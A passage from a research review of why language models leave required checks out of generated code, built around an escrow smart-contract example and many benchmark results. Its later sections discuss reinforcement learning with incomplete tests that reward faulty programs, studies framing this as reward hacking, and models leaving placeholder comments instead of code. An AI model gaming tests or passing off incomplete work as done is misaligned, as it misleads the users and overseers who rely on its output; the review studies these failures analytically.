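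The token limit affected the results. Raising only that limit moved the point at which DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped below 50% from three constraints to five. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second place when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Most of the models ran with the lower limit, so part of the measured decline may come from models running out of tokens.

For self-correction, the same three models were asked to check and revise their own answers. Joint success did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus, but it rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least reliable of the three.

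In the retry test, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success if any of the five answers met every constraint. If the attempts were independent, a prompt with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of at least one success in five. The largest gains for the three models would then be 51 to 54 percentage points, but they were actually 22 to 24. The models tended to fail on the same prompts each time, even though the five answers nearly always had different wording.

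These results are compatible if a model fails on roughly the same prompts each time. The retry figures are optimistic, as with pass@k in LLM-FSM, because a program picked out the successful answer. A model that regularly overlooks the escrow's deadline may omit it from the contract in each of five attempts.

### Dozens or hundreds of simple instructions

IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in 2025, goes well beyond twelve obligations by asking for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's review, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500, so about 160 were missing. Some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while other models declined steadily from early on. At high numbers, most errors were omissions rather than variants of the required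 word, which is some evidence that an overloaded model tends to drop an instruction completely instead of carrying it out wrongly.

Kutomanov objects that tests of this kind don't isolate the effect of the number of instructions. All the required words have to fit into one coherent report, so each new word also makes the writing harder. When a score falls, nobody can tell how much is due to the model losing track of instructions and how much to the harder writing.

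Kutomanov's own test avoids this problem by using text without meaning. The model receives a text of unrelated words and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. The rules don't affect one another, and each position has exactly one right answer. GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the *SmartEval* contracts, made 642,430 replacements over 2,958 requests. It could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the rules applied to every word in the text.

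By that measure, the escrow's 25 obligations are within GPT-4o mini's capacity in the easier condition. But 95% is a low standard for a program. If the model met each obligation 95% of the time, a contract with 25 obligations would be complete 28% of the time, and one with 37 would be complete 15% of the time. Swapping words is also simpler than turning a sentence about a deadline into Solidity, so the model's reliability on real obligations could well be lower.

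### Extra requirements in requests for code

Harada and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment with code, adding up to six style instructions to 500 short Python problems. The instructions covered things like indentation, line length, variable names and a license notice. As with text, the product rule was much more accurate when the individual success rates came from the full prompts. With six instructions, the product of those rates was within 1 percentage point of the joint success rate, while the product of the rates for instructions given alone was off by 31 points.

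Much of the loss came from a single instruction. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to the maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, but only 20% of the time when given all six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The license notice may be responsible, since its standard text has long lines that can exceed the limit once they are indented or marked as comments. If so, the models failed to apply the rule to one block of text rather than losing track of it altogether.

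The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed roughly constant as the number of style instructions increased. Extra requirements made the models less likely to meet all of them, but not worse at the underlying task.

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) covers requirements closer to a program's content, such as using a binary search tree or keeping a list under 100 elements. It starts with one requirement per task and adds others one at a time. These are GPT-4o's results for requirements about data structures, with the joint success rate expected if the model met each requirement independently.

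| Requirements | Average met | All met, predicted | All met, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 24% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 11% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 42.4% | 3% | 18.8% |

Joint success fell by two-thirds but was still about six times higher than independence predicts for four requirements. The requirements build on each other. A program that doesn't use the requested tree will probably also fail a requirement about the tree's size or operations, so failures cluster in the same programs. Differences between models cannot explain the gap, because a single model produced all the results here.

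The same benchmark tested whether models could fix a violation after a checker told them which requirement they had violated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 63.0% to 71.2% after one round and 83.4% after four, while GPT-4o's rose from 62.1% to 78.6% after four. The starting rates match the models' averages on tasks with one requirement, so the gains are probably little evidence of how well a model would find one omission among 25 requirements. The checker also did the hardest part of the repair by identifying the violated requirement.

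Some additions to a prompt barely change how many problems a model solves. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 Python problems under 27 conditions, which combined an output format (none, JSON or XML), a persona such as a senior developer, and a level of urgency. GPT-4.1 solved 89.6% of the problems with a plain prompt and between 84.8% and 90.9% across all 27 conditions. GPT-4.1-mini's results varied about as little.

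Jadhav and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini scored up to 12.2 points lower with combined constraints than the separate effects would predict. The prediction was high because some of the additions had raised the score when used alone. The combination cancelled those gains, and the score in the worst case was 73.2%, compared with 73.8% for a plain prompt. More importantly, none of these additions changes what the program has to do. The results show that a longer and busier prompt need not hurt performance, which makes it less likely that prompt length alone explains the omissions in complex programs.

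### How far text constraints resemble program obligations

A constraint on a text often restricts every sentence in it, so adding another constraint can make the existing ones harder to meet. Most of the escrow's obligations occupy separate lines, so checking the deadline doesn't make it harder to log the refund. Reliability should therefore fall more slowly as a program gains obligations than it did in Vasileva's experiment, and her figure of 92% per added constraint should not be applied to code.

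One omission can also make correct code fail. If the escrow's fund function accepts the money but lacks the line that changes the state to Funded, the state guards in confirmDelivery, dispute and refund will reject every call, even though each guard is correct, and the buyer's money will be stuck. The model has missed only one of 25 obligations, but an execution test would find four of the five functions unusable or unreachable. A count of failed tests would therefore greatly overstate how much the model left out.

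Shared code also links obligations. Only the buyer may call three of the escrow's functions, and a developer would usually write that check once, as a modifier, and attach it to all three. If such reuse reduced the 25 obligations to 15 independent ones, a model with 95% reliability would produce a complete contract 46% of the time instead of 28%. However, an error in the modifier would remove all three checks.

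Harada et al. and Vasileva also left out conditional instructions, the form that most guards take. An example is "Refund the buyer, but only if the deadline has passed and nobody has opened a dispute." A program can issue the refund but omit both conditions. Measuring p for such obligations would require specifications with a known list of conditions and a separate test for each one.

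## Why obligations are lost while the code is being written

Compounding explains how a low error rate can spoil most long programs, but not why a model misses an obligation in the first place. The specification may lose influence as the code grows, or a requirement's influence may depend on its position in the prompt. The model may lose track of what it has already written, or make an early design choice that rules out a later check. Requirements may also interfere with each other. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the suspected cause and measure the effect on the output, but most of these use short programs or ordinary text.

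### Fading attention to the specification

Language models connect one part of a text to another through a mechanism called attention. Before producing a token, the model gives a weight to every earlier token in the specification and the code so far, and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. It repeats this in dozens of layers, each with many heads that compute separate weights. Within a head the weights add up to 1, so the weight given to each new token of code leaves less for the specification.

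The escrow specification takes up perhaps 90 tokens. If the model has written 600 tokens of Solidity by the time it reaches the refund function, the specification makes up only 13% of the combined tokens. This shrinking share doesn't necessarily make the model miss anything, because models don't weight tokens equally. An attention head can put almost all its weight on the word "deadline" when that word is relevant.

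Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, found that the share of last-layer attention going to the prompt gradually fell as five code models wrote solutions to programming problems. A second measure, based on how sensitive the output was to each token, fell in much the same way. Failed programs were also longer than correct ones, by about 40% on easy and medium contest problems and by nearly 100% on hard ones. But a model that misunderstands a problem may well write more code, so the extra length could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

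Tian and Zhang's intervention is more informative. At every step, their method runs the model twice, once normally and once with the prompt hidden behind meaningless tokens. The difference between the two runs is the prompt's contribution, which the method then exaggerates:

new score = ω × (score with the prompt) + (1 − ω) × (score with the prompt hidden)

The score is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting the numbers into probabilities. An ω of 1 changes nothing, and 1.25 worked well in every setting.

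Suppose the model has just written the state check in the refund function. In this invented example, starting another `require` scores 2.0 with the prompt and 1.0 without it, while moving on to the payment scores 2.1 either way. Normally the model moves on and leaves out the deadline check. With ω = 1.25, another `require` scores 1.25 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 1.0 = 2.25, while moving on still scores 2.1, so the model writes the deadline check.

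Tian and Zhang tried this on six models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the share of problems solved rose by about 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 12.9 points for the model that gained most. Some of the programs this fixed had clearly left out a requirement. When asked to count uppercase vowels, CodeLlama left out the uppercase condition, then included it once the prompt was given more weight.

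The main experiment somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The method was applied only after a first attempt had failed its tests, so it could repair programs but never break a working one. When no tests were available and the method ran all the time, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points. This is still an improvement, and it means the prompt often had too little influence on the code.

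The method strengthens the prompt equally at the first token and the last, so it would also help a model that had given the prompt too little weight from the start. Its gains therefore don't show that the prompt's influence had faded. Two further results fit fading. The method gained nothing on multiple-choice questions, where the model writes hardly any text, and it gained more on HumanEval's longest prompts (11.7 points) than on its shortest (1.1 points). But a longer prompt should keep a larger share of attention, unless the programs get longer too. The prompt-length figures also don't match the main results. One model solved 66.4% of HumanEval in the main experiment, but its results for the three equal groups of prompts average only 52.3%.

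In another of their results, strengthening the whole problem description gained 5.5 points on HumanEval, while strengthening only the words that programmers had marked as important gained 3.7. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, because if models failed by overlooking important words, strengthening exactly those words should have helped most.

A better test of fading would strengthen the prompt's influence only in the later part of a program. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a method that could do this, because it divides the output into stages and can set the prompt's influence separately for each. However, the method is meant for explaining deliberately obscured code rather than writing new code, and its suggested setting gives the prompt more influence early on and less later.

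Code correctness may not depend on how much the model attends to the problem description. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered a model by changing internal features associated with correct or incorrect code. Steering toward correct code raised the share of attention on the prompt's test cases by 14.6 points, and steering toward incorrect code lowered it by 12.7. Attention to the problem description fell slightly in both cases. The paper measured attention at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so these results don't show whether attention fades as the model writes.

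Some failures occur from the start of a response. Vasileva examined 4,022 responses that broke a ban on using a particular letter, and 70.6% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response. The banned letters are fairly common, so a model that ignores the ban will break it almost immediately. In most of these responses, the model apparently never applied the rule. If fading attention were the cause, we would expect the model to follow the rule for a while before breaking it.

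### Where a requirement stands in the prompt

If models give more weight to some parts of a prompt than others, the order of the requirements could determine which ones get lost. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,000 requests for business texts such as marketing emails, each with 1 to 20 constraints in shuffled order. Llama, Qwen3 and a small DeepSeek model followed early constraints more reliably than late ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral followed late ones more reliably.

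The preference for early constraints may partly be an artifact of how Purpura and colleagues calculated their results. They used every prompt that had a constraint at a given position, so the result for the first position includes lists of every length, while the result for the twentieth includes only lists of 20, where nearly all the models did worse. That alone would make late positions look harder. It can't explain why three models did better on late constraints, so position probably does matter for at least some models.

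In a larger experiment that also shuffled the constraints, Vasileva found almost no effect of position. The correlation between a constraint's position and whether the model met it averaged 0.029 in size, and its direction changed with the number of constraints. At its largest, it explained less than half a percent of the variation. She contrasts this with *Order Matters* (2025), which gave models the same constraints in different orders and found effects of up to 25%.

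These findings don't necessarily conflict. Vasileva's figures appear to combine 15 models, so if some follow early constraints better and others follow late ones better, the effects could cancel out. A correlation would also fail to show a dip in the middle if models followed the first and last constraints equally well. A low average correlation therefore doesn't rule out a strong position effect in a particular model.

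Still, an obligation's position in the specification is unlikely to be the main reason models omit it from code. The escrow specification is only 68 words long, so the deadline is not far from either end. Models also differ in whether they favor the beginning or the end of a text, but all 18 models in the LLM-FSM study did worse as the state machines grew.

### Keeping track of what remains

A language model can only infer from the text so far which items on a list remain, whereas an ordinary program would keep a counter. The function names in the escrow contract help, because once the code contains fund, confirmDelivery, dispute and resolve, only refund is left. Inside the refund function, though, nothing shows that a deadline check is missing, because a function with two guards looks as finished as one with three.

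Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, tested this kind of bookkeeping with a task that required almost no programming. They gave 11 open-weight models a list of long decimal numbers and asked for Python code that assigned each one to its own variable. A copy counted as perfect only if every number appeared digit for digit. For each list length, they ran two batches of 1,100 attempts with slightly different instructions.

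| Numbers in the list | Perfect copies in each batch | Average share copied | Most numbers copied in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44.1% and 38.5% | 63.5% | 100 |
| 300 | none | 15.7% | 269 |
| 500 | none | 7.1% | 271 |

Haque and colleagues attribute this collapse to models losing their place, but they did not vary anything that would test the explanation. The last column suggests a simpler cause, a limit on the length of the output. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied at most 269 numbers from the lists of 300 and 271 from the lists of 500. The second-best, gpt-oss-20b, copied at most 265 and 259. An output limit would make a model stop near the same number each time, which losing its place would not explain. Haque and colleagues mention such a limit as a possibility but had no record of output lengths to check.

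About 45% of attempts at 300 numbers and 56.5% at 500 contained none of the numbers, which a limit on output explains less easily. In these runs, the model may have lost track of the task completely, or the server may have cut off part of the long prompt before the model saw it.

The results for lists of 100, which are more relevant to programs, depended heavily on the model. gpt-oss-120b copied all 100 numbers in every run, while six of the other models never produced a perfect copy. Models therefore don't inevitably lose items from a long, monotonous list. The escrow's 25 obligations are also far easier to tell apart than 100 random numbers.

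Vasileva's experiments with text support the idea somewhat better. A model has to track structural requirements, such as an exact number of sentences, throughout the text. With each added constraint, these requirements lost twice as much of their original pass rate as vocabulary requirements did. But a guard is more like a required word than a sentence count, so losing count probably explains only some of the omissions in code.

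### What a fixed number of layers can track

Results from theoretical computer science point to a limit on how well transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, can track a changing state. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token, however long the input is. Some problems seem to need more steps as the input grows. A standard example is working out the final order of five objects in a row after a series of swaps. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve this problem for series of every length without first writing out intermediate steps.

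The limit no longer applies if the model is allowed to write down the order after each swap. Each new token gets another pass through all the layers, and each pass has to handle only one swap. A reasoning model can do this before it answers.

Writing a state machine, unlike running one, doesn't require a model to track the current state, so a missing state guard doesn't show that the model can't track states. To write the escrow's refund function, the model needs only one row of the state table, not the history of earlier calls. The same is true of a controller with 59 states, provided the specification describes the transitions one by one, as LLM-FSM's specifications do.

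Running the escrow would not be difficult for a transformer either, because the contract never returns to an earlier state. The theoretical limit matters when a model has to trace a long series of events without writing down the intermediate steps, for example when it checks its own program. *RFCLLM*, the study of internet protocols, found a weakness of this kind.

While writing a program, a model mainly has to track which obligations the code already contains. Everything it has written stays in its context, so it can search the refund function for a deadline check without reconstructing how the function was written. This search can still fail. Haque and colleagues point to research on "over-squashing", in which many earlier tokens have almost no influence on the next one. Such a failure would come from weak influence, much like fading attention, and not from having too few layers.

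### Early commitment to an incomplete design

A model that writes from top to bottom chooses its variables before it writes most of the code that uses them. Suppose it begins the escrow contract like this:

```solidity
enum State { Created, Funded, Closed }
State public state;
```

The Disputed state is missing. The code still compiles, but when the model reaches the dispute function, it has no state to move the contract to, so the function may only log the event. The resolve function has no Disputed state to check, and the closest available guard is `require(state == State.Funded)`. The arbiter could then award the money when nobody had opened a dispute. Because the contract stays in Funded during a dispute, a buyer could also collect a refund after the deadline, before the arbiter decided.

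Leaving out the state variable altogether would be worse. The five state guards test that variable and the five transitions change it, so one missing declaration would cause 10 of the 25 obligations to be lost.

If a model detects the problem while writing the dispute function, Solidity still lets it declare a new variable there, such as `bool disputed`, and test it in resolve and refund. But the model has already written confirmDelivery without that test, so confirmDelivery will still accept calls during a dispute.

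If early commitment is a common cause, omissions should cluster around missing declarations, and supplying the right declarations should restore the guards that depend on them. An experiment could give the same model either a complete or an incomplete set of states to start from, then count the guards in the rest of the program. The evidence discussed here is less direct, so early commitment is still a hypothesis.

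Tian and Zhang similarly suggest that an unhelpful variable created early on can affect later steps, but their experiments don't isolate this effect. In Java experiments by He and colleagues, models did far better when they started from a code skeleton, but the skeleton also supplied the names that the tests relied on, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better early choices.

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that went wrong because of one choice. The problem was to find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The right method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest path through the network. The model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers deleted a line stating the maximum length of a road, the same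 model used the right method. They believe that this line, together with a warning about large numbers, had suggested the wrong approach. The cue came from the prompt, not the model's own code, so the example shows only how much can depend on an early choice.

### Length and interference between requirements

Early research on long outputs drew attention to the effect of length. LongGenBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested models on writing texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with particular details at particular points, and models did worse as the texts grew. But a longer text usually also has more to keep track of, so a result like this can't show which of the two caused the decline.

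Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, came closer to separating them. They collected problems that a model had solved and derived five constraints from each correct solution, concerning its method, length, style, keywords and structure. Then they added these constraints to the problem and asked the same model to solve it again. The problem was still solvable, because the first solution already met the constraints.

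Even so, the models failed many problems they had solved before, and the drop was largest for code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 92.6% of its programming problems, but GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% and GLM-Z1-32B only 38.2%. Seven of the 21 models fell below 60%.

To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, Qi and colleagues lengthened mathematics problems to match the versions with constraints, without changing their meaning. The table shows the share of previously solved problems that each model failed.

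| Model | Failed with longer wording | Failed with added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| Nemotron 14B | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 8.7% |

Longer wording caused an average loss of 5.4%, about half the 10.6% loss from added constraints, though Qi and colleagues call the loss from wording negligible. The constraints harmed every model beyond the effect of length. Placing them before the problem instead of after it changed the results by between −6.0 and +3.5 points, with no consistent direction. The comparison covers only mathematics, so it can't show how much of the much larger loss in code was due to length.

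The design also exaggerates the harm, because it starts with only solved problems. Almost any change to a prompt makes a model fail some problems it used to solve and solve some it used to fail, and Qi and colleagues count only the new failures. Akli and colleagues counted both. When they made the wording of 1,055 contest problems vaguer, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 64 (12%) of the roughly 539 it had solved. But it also solved 52 it had previously failed, so its overall success rate fell by only about one percentage point.

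This may be why style instructions barely affected functional test results in Harada and colleagues' experiment, and why Jadhav and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's results varied so little. Both studies measured overall success across all the problems. Reshuffling of this kind could account for most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's small loss, but it is very unlikely to explain a model losing half its correct programs.

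The type of constraint mattered too. When the smaller models received only one constraint with a programming problem, they solved 87% of the problems if the constraint concerned method or structure, 74% if it concerned length, and 70% if it concerned keywords. The escrow's obligations are more like the constraints on method and structure. They are also part of the task itself, whereas a rule about keywords is added to a program that would work without it.

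Qi and colleagues also compared attention in successful and failed answers to mathematics problems. Attention to the constraints was higher in the failed answers, and the gap widened toward the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints disrupts the reasoning. The reverse is also possible, since a model whose reasoning is already failing may refer back to its instructions more often. Either way, fading attention to the constraints does not explain these failures.

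If meeting one requirement made another more likely to fail, their results would be negatively correlated. Among the pairs of text constraints that Vasileva compared, the most negative correlation was a weak −0.055. A general strain that made every requirement slightly less likely to be met would not produce negative correlations, and it would fit her results better than conflict between particular pairs.

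### Requirements that the prompt leaves vague

Some obligations are missing from the code because the prompt never stated them clearly. If this is common, more detailed specifications should improve code even though they are longer.

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 developers, who each used ChatGPT to write one of two Python programs. One program suggested meeting times, and the other checked whether a set of requests could share limited resources. Developers working on the same program received the same short description. A third could start prompting at once, a third first filled in a basic template, and a third first had to write down every constraint, edge case, forbidden behavior and invariant (a property that must always hold). The researchers then ran 33 tests that the developers had not seen.

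| Written specification | Average tests failed, out of 33 | Failed tests of constraints | Failed tests of invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 76.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic template | 19.7 | 71.1% | 85.4% |
| Detailed template | 11.4 | 51.4% | 31.5% |

The detailed template nearly halved the failures, while the basic one made little difference. The gap between the groups was large and statistically significant in a simple comparison. In a second analysis that adjusted for the task, it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so its exact size is uncertain. Onagh and Nayebi also tested whether the developers with the detailed template did better because they put more effort into prompting, and found that this did not explain the gap.

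Most of the failures without a written specification probably happened because nobody had given the model the rules, not because it forgot them. The 51% of constraint tests that programs still failed with the detailed template are harder to interpret. Some developers will have missed rules the researchers had in mind, and others wrote rules down but left them out of their prompts. Developers who reused more of their specification in their prompts had fewer failures on average (14.1 compared with 19.5), though the difference was not significant. The remaining failures may involve rules that ChatGPT received but left out of the code, but we can't tell from the experiment how many there were.

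The kind of detail matters as well as the amount. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, tested Llama and Qwen models on the same programming problems with descriptions that ranged from minimal to very detailed. The most helpful additions were exact descriptions of inputs and outputs, instructions for edge cases and a breakdown of the solution into steps. An explicit deadline rule in the escrow specification would be such a detail.

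Akli and colleagues deleted one requirement from each prompt. On HumanEval, where a short description contains nearly all the information, the share of problems solved fell by an average of 11.8 points across ten models. On the contest problems, it fell by only 0.9 points. Those prompts also include input formats and worked examples, which often repeat what the description says, so a model could frequently recover the deleted requirement from them.

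Deleting a requirement sometimes helped, as in the road problem. With requirements deleted, each model solved an average of 29 contest problems it had previously failed, and failed 39 it had previously solved. In many of the newly solved problems, the deleted line had apparently led the model to use a familiar but unsuitable method or to read the input in the wrong format.

For the escrow contract, the results on repetition suggest adding an example, such as a refund request that arrives a day early and must fail. The example would restate the deadline rule more concretely. However, Akli and colleagues tested the effect of removing one of several statements, which is not quite the same as adding a second statement of a rule the model has overlooked.

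## How training shapes what models leave out

The causes discussed so far operate while a model is writing, but training may also make some omissions more likely. A model may have learned the usual form of a program so well that it misses an unusual condition. Its training may have rewarded code that passed incomplete tests, or it may have picked up a habit of shortening long answers. Researchers have run experiments on familiar tasks and on incomplete tests, though only with short Python programs. Shortening remains largely untested as a cause.

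### Falling back on the usual program

Suppose most escrow contracts in a model's training data let the buyer reclaim the money at any time before delivery. The model might then write that version of the refund function even when the specification adds a deadline.

*Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) reports errors of this kind in Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. Codex correctly solved a known problem that asked for the sum of a set's elements, but it still returned code for the sum when the problem asked for the product instead. It failed 17 of 20 problems altered in this way, often by returning the solution to the original.

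In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models. They used GPT-5 to change one piece of logic in the reference solution to each of 1,518 short Python tasks, then adjust the description to match. As a control, they also had GPT-5 reword the original descriptions without changing the tasks. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the models lost on average.

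| Task set | Description reworded | Logic changed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (378 simpler tasks) | 0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks) | 5.4% | 45.9% |

On the harder set, Llama 4 Maverick solved 48.6% of the old tasks and 29.4% of the new ones. Four programmers judged most of the new tasks to be as difficult as the old ones, and the rest were split about evenly between easier and harder, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

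A drop in accuracy doesn't show how often the models reverted to the original program. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues multiply the loss in accuracy by the similarity between the model's code and the original solution. But a correct answer should resemble the original solution too, because only one piece of logic changed. Running the failed programs on the original task's tests would give a more direct count.

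GPT-5 also had instructions not to add `if` statements, so it changed existing rules instead of adding conditions. For the escrow, the equivalent would be to allow refunds only before the deadline, rather than to add a deadline to a contract that normally has none. The experiment makes it likely that familiar patterns cause some errors, but it doesn't show how often models miss conditions.

The training method may matter. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate reference solutions, then tested it on other BigCodeBench tasks. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 27.6%, but its reversion score also rose, from 0.07 to 0.18. Reinforcement learning that rewarded working code raised accuracy to 26.8% and the reversion score only to 0.08. Part of this difference could be stylistic, because a model trained to imitate reference solutions will write code that looks more like them, which raises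 the score even if the model handles the changed logic just as well.

### Obligations that the tests never check

In reinforcement learning on test results, a model writes several programs for each task, the tests run on each program, and training makes the more successful programs more likely. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, use a common formula for how strongly training favors each program:

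advantage = (program's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight escrow contracts, all correct except that four lack the refund deadline. If the tests call refund only after the deadline, all eight contracts pass and earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Adding a test that calls refund a day early would give the complete contracts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. With only the original tests, if the group also contained contracts that failed them, training would make every passing contract more likely, including those without the deadline.

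Incomplete tests are common in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems from open-source projects. *UTBoost* (2025) and *SWE-ABS* (2026) describe ways to add stronger tests automatically. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write new tests separately for each solution, and included DeepSWE, a newer set of larger tasks.

| Source | Benchmark | Passing solutions checked | Rejected by new tests |
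|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Lite | 599 | 28.4% |
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Verified | 584 | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |

Not all of these failures are omissions, and the rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Yao and colleagues kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and a reviewing model agreed that the task required the behavior. But *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that a model-based review found only 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE solutions wrong (under 1%). Part of the gap may be because Yao and colleagues count any violated requirement, including unusual cases such as assigning a reversed list to itself.

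Faulty solutions also get into training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had qualified as training examples for a coding model by passing their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference solution on a case described in the task. A reviewing model classified more than half of these differences as harmless, but it classified 6.9% of the 873 solutions as wrong. One of the wrong solutions dropped the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 entries in a registry. A model trained to imitate these solutions learns from examples with missing checks and steps.

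*Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a similar case in reinforcement learning. A model wrote tests that covered only one of the two places in the code they should have covered, so a wrong solution earned the reward. Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 training tasks and found 1,091 whose tests would reject some correct solutions.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines whether training with incomplete tests produces a worse model. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, five times with about 3 tests per task and five times with a separate set of about 105 per task. On new tasks, the models trained with more tests had a pass rate only 0.20 percentage points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74).

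The weaker tests rewarded faulty code. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, about 48% were actually wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training with incomplete tests apparently left existing errors in place without adding new ones, as we would expect from the escrow example.

It is less clear why the stronger tests did not remove more of the errors. The training was short, and with either set of tests it improved the model by less than three points on new tasks of the same kind, so there was little room for a difference between the two sets. Larger models may also respond differently. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that training widens the gap between what a test measures and what the user wants.

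The larger a program is, the more an incomplete set of tests can miss. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents specifications and visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but an agent that couldn't make the features work together would have the same gap. They also did not train any models, so their results don't show what models learn from training with incomplete tests.

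### Placeholders and cut-off code

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 Turbo was "lazy" because it often wrote a comment such as "add the remaining logic here" instead of code. In January 2024, OpenAI released an update meant to reduce the problem. These complaints don't show how often current models leave placeholders, and reliable counts for those models are hard to find.

A Solidity function that contains only a comment can still compile, so the compilation rate would not reveal a placeholder, though a text search would often find it.

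Cut-off output is a different problem, and it probably explains few of the omissions in contracts that compile, because a Solidity file that stops early will usually lack a closing brace and fail to compile. *LatentMD* (2026) reports that 12.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, and 26.1% of its answers in Go, stopped because the model reached a limit of 7,168 tokens. For most other models, the figure was under 1%.

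### Training that rewards complete answers

If training contributes to omissions, rewarding completeness should reduce them. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks in which every stated requirement had at least one hidden check. The reward was the share of checks that passed, or zero if the program broke something that had worked before. After training, the model solved 43.4% of DeepSWE tasks, up from 31.0%.

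One task had 20 requirements, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The original model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. Mehta and colleagues focused on tasks that only the trained model solved and did not count omissions across all the tasks. They also did not train a comparison model with some requirements left unchecked, so the gain may come from practice on good tasks in general. They work for Surge AI, the company that built the tasks.

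*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares 30 pairs of attempts from before and after similar training, which rewarded the model only for passing every hidden test. In 13 pairs, the original model dropped or misread a requirement. In 8 others, it checked its work but missed the error.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, focused on prompts with many constraints, mostly for text. They took existing answers and added properties of those answers, such as length, keywords and tone, to the prompts as constraints. Several models then wrote new answers and voted for the best. Guo and colleagues trained two small models on 30,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for the share of constraints they met. The table shows how often answers met all their constraints at four levels, from the fewest constraints to the most.

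| Level | Llama 3.1 8B, source data | Llama, RECAST | Llama, RECAST and reinforcement learning | Qwen 2.5 7B, source data | Qwen, RECAST | Qwen, RECAST and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 18.5% | 17.0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% |

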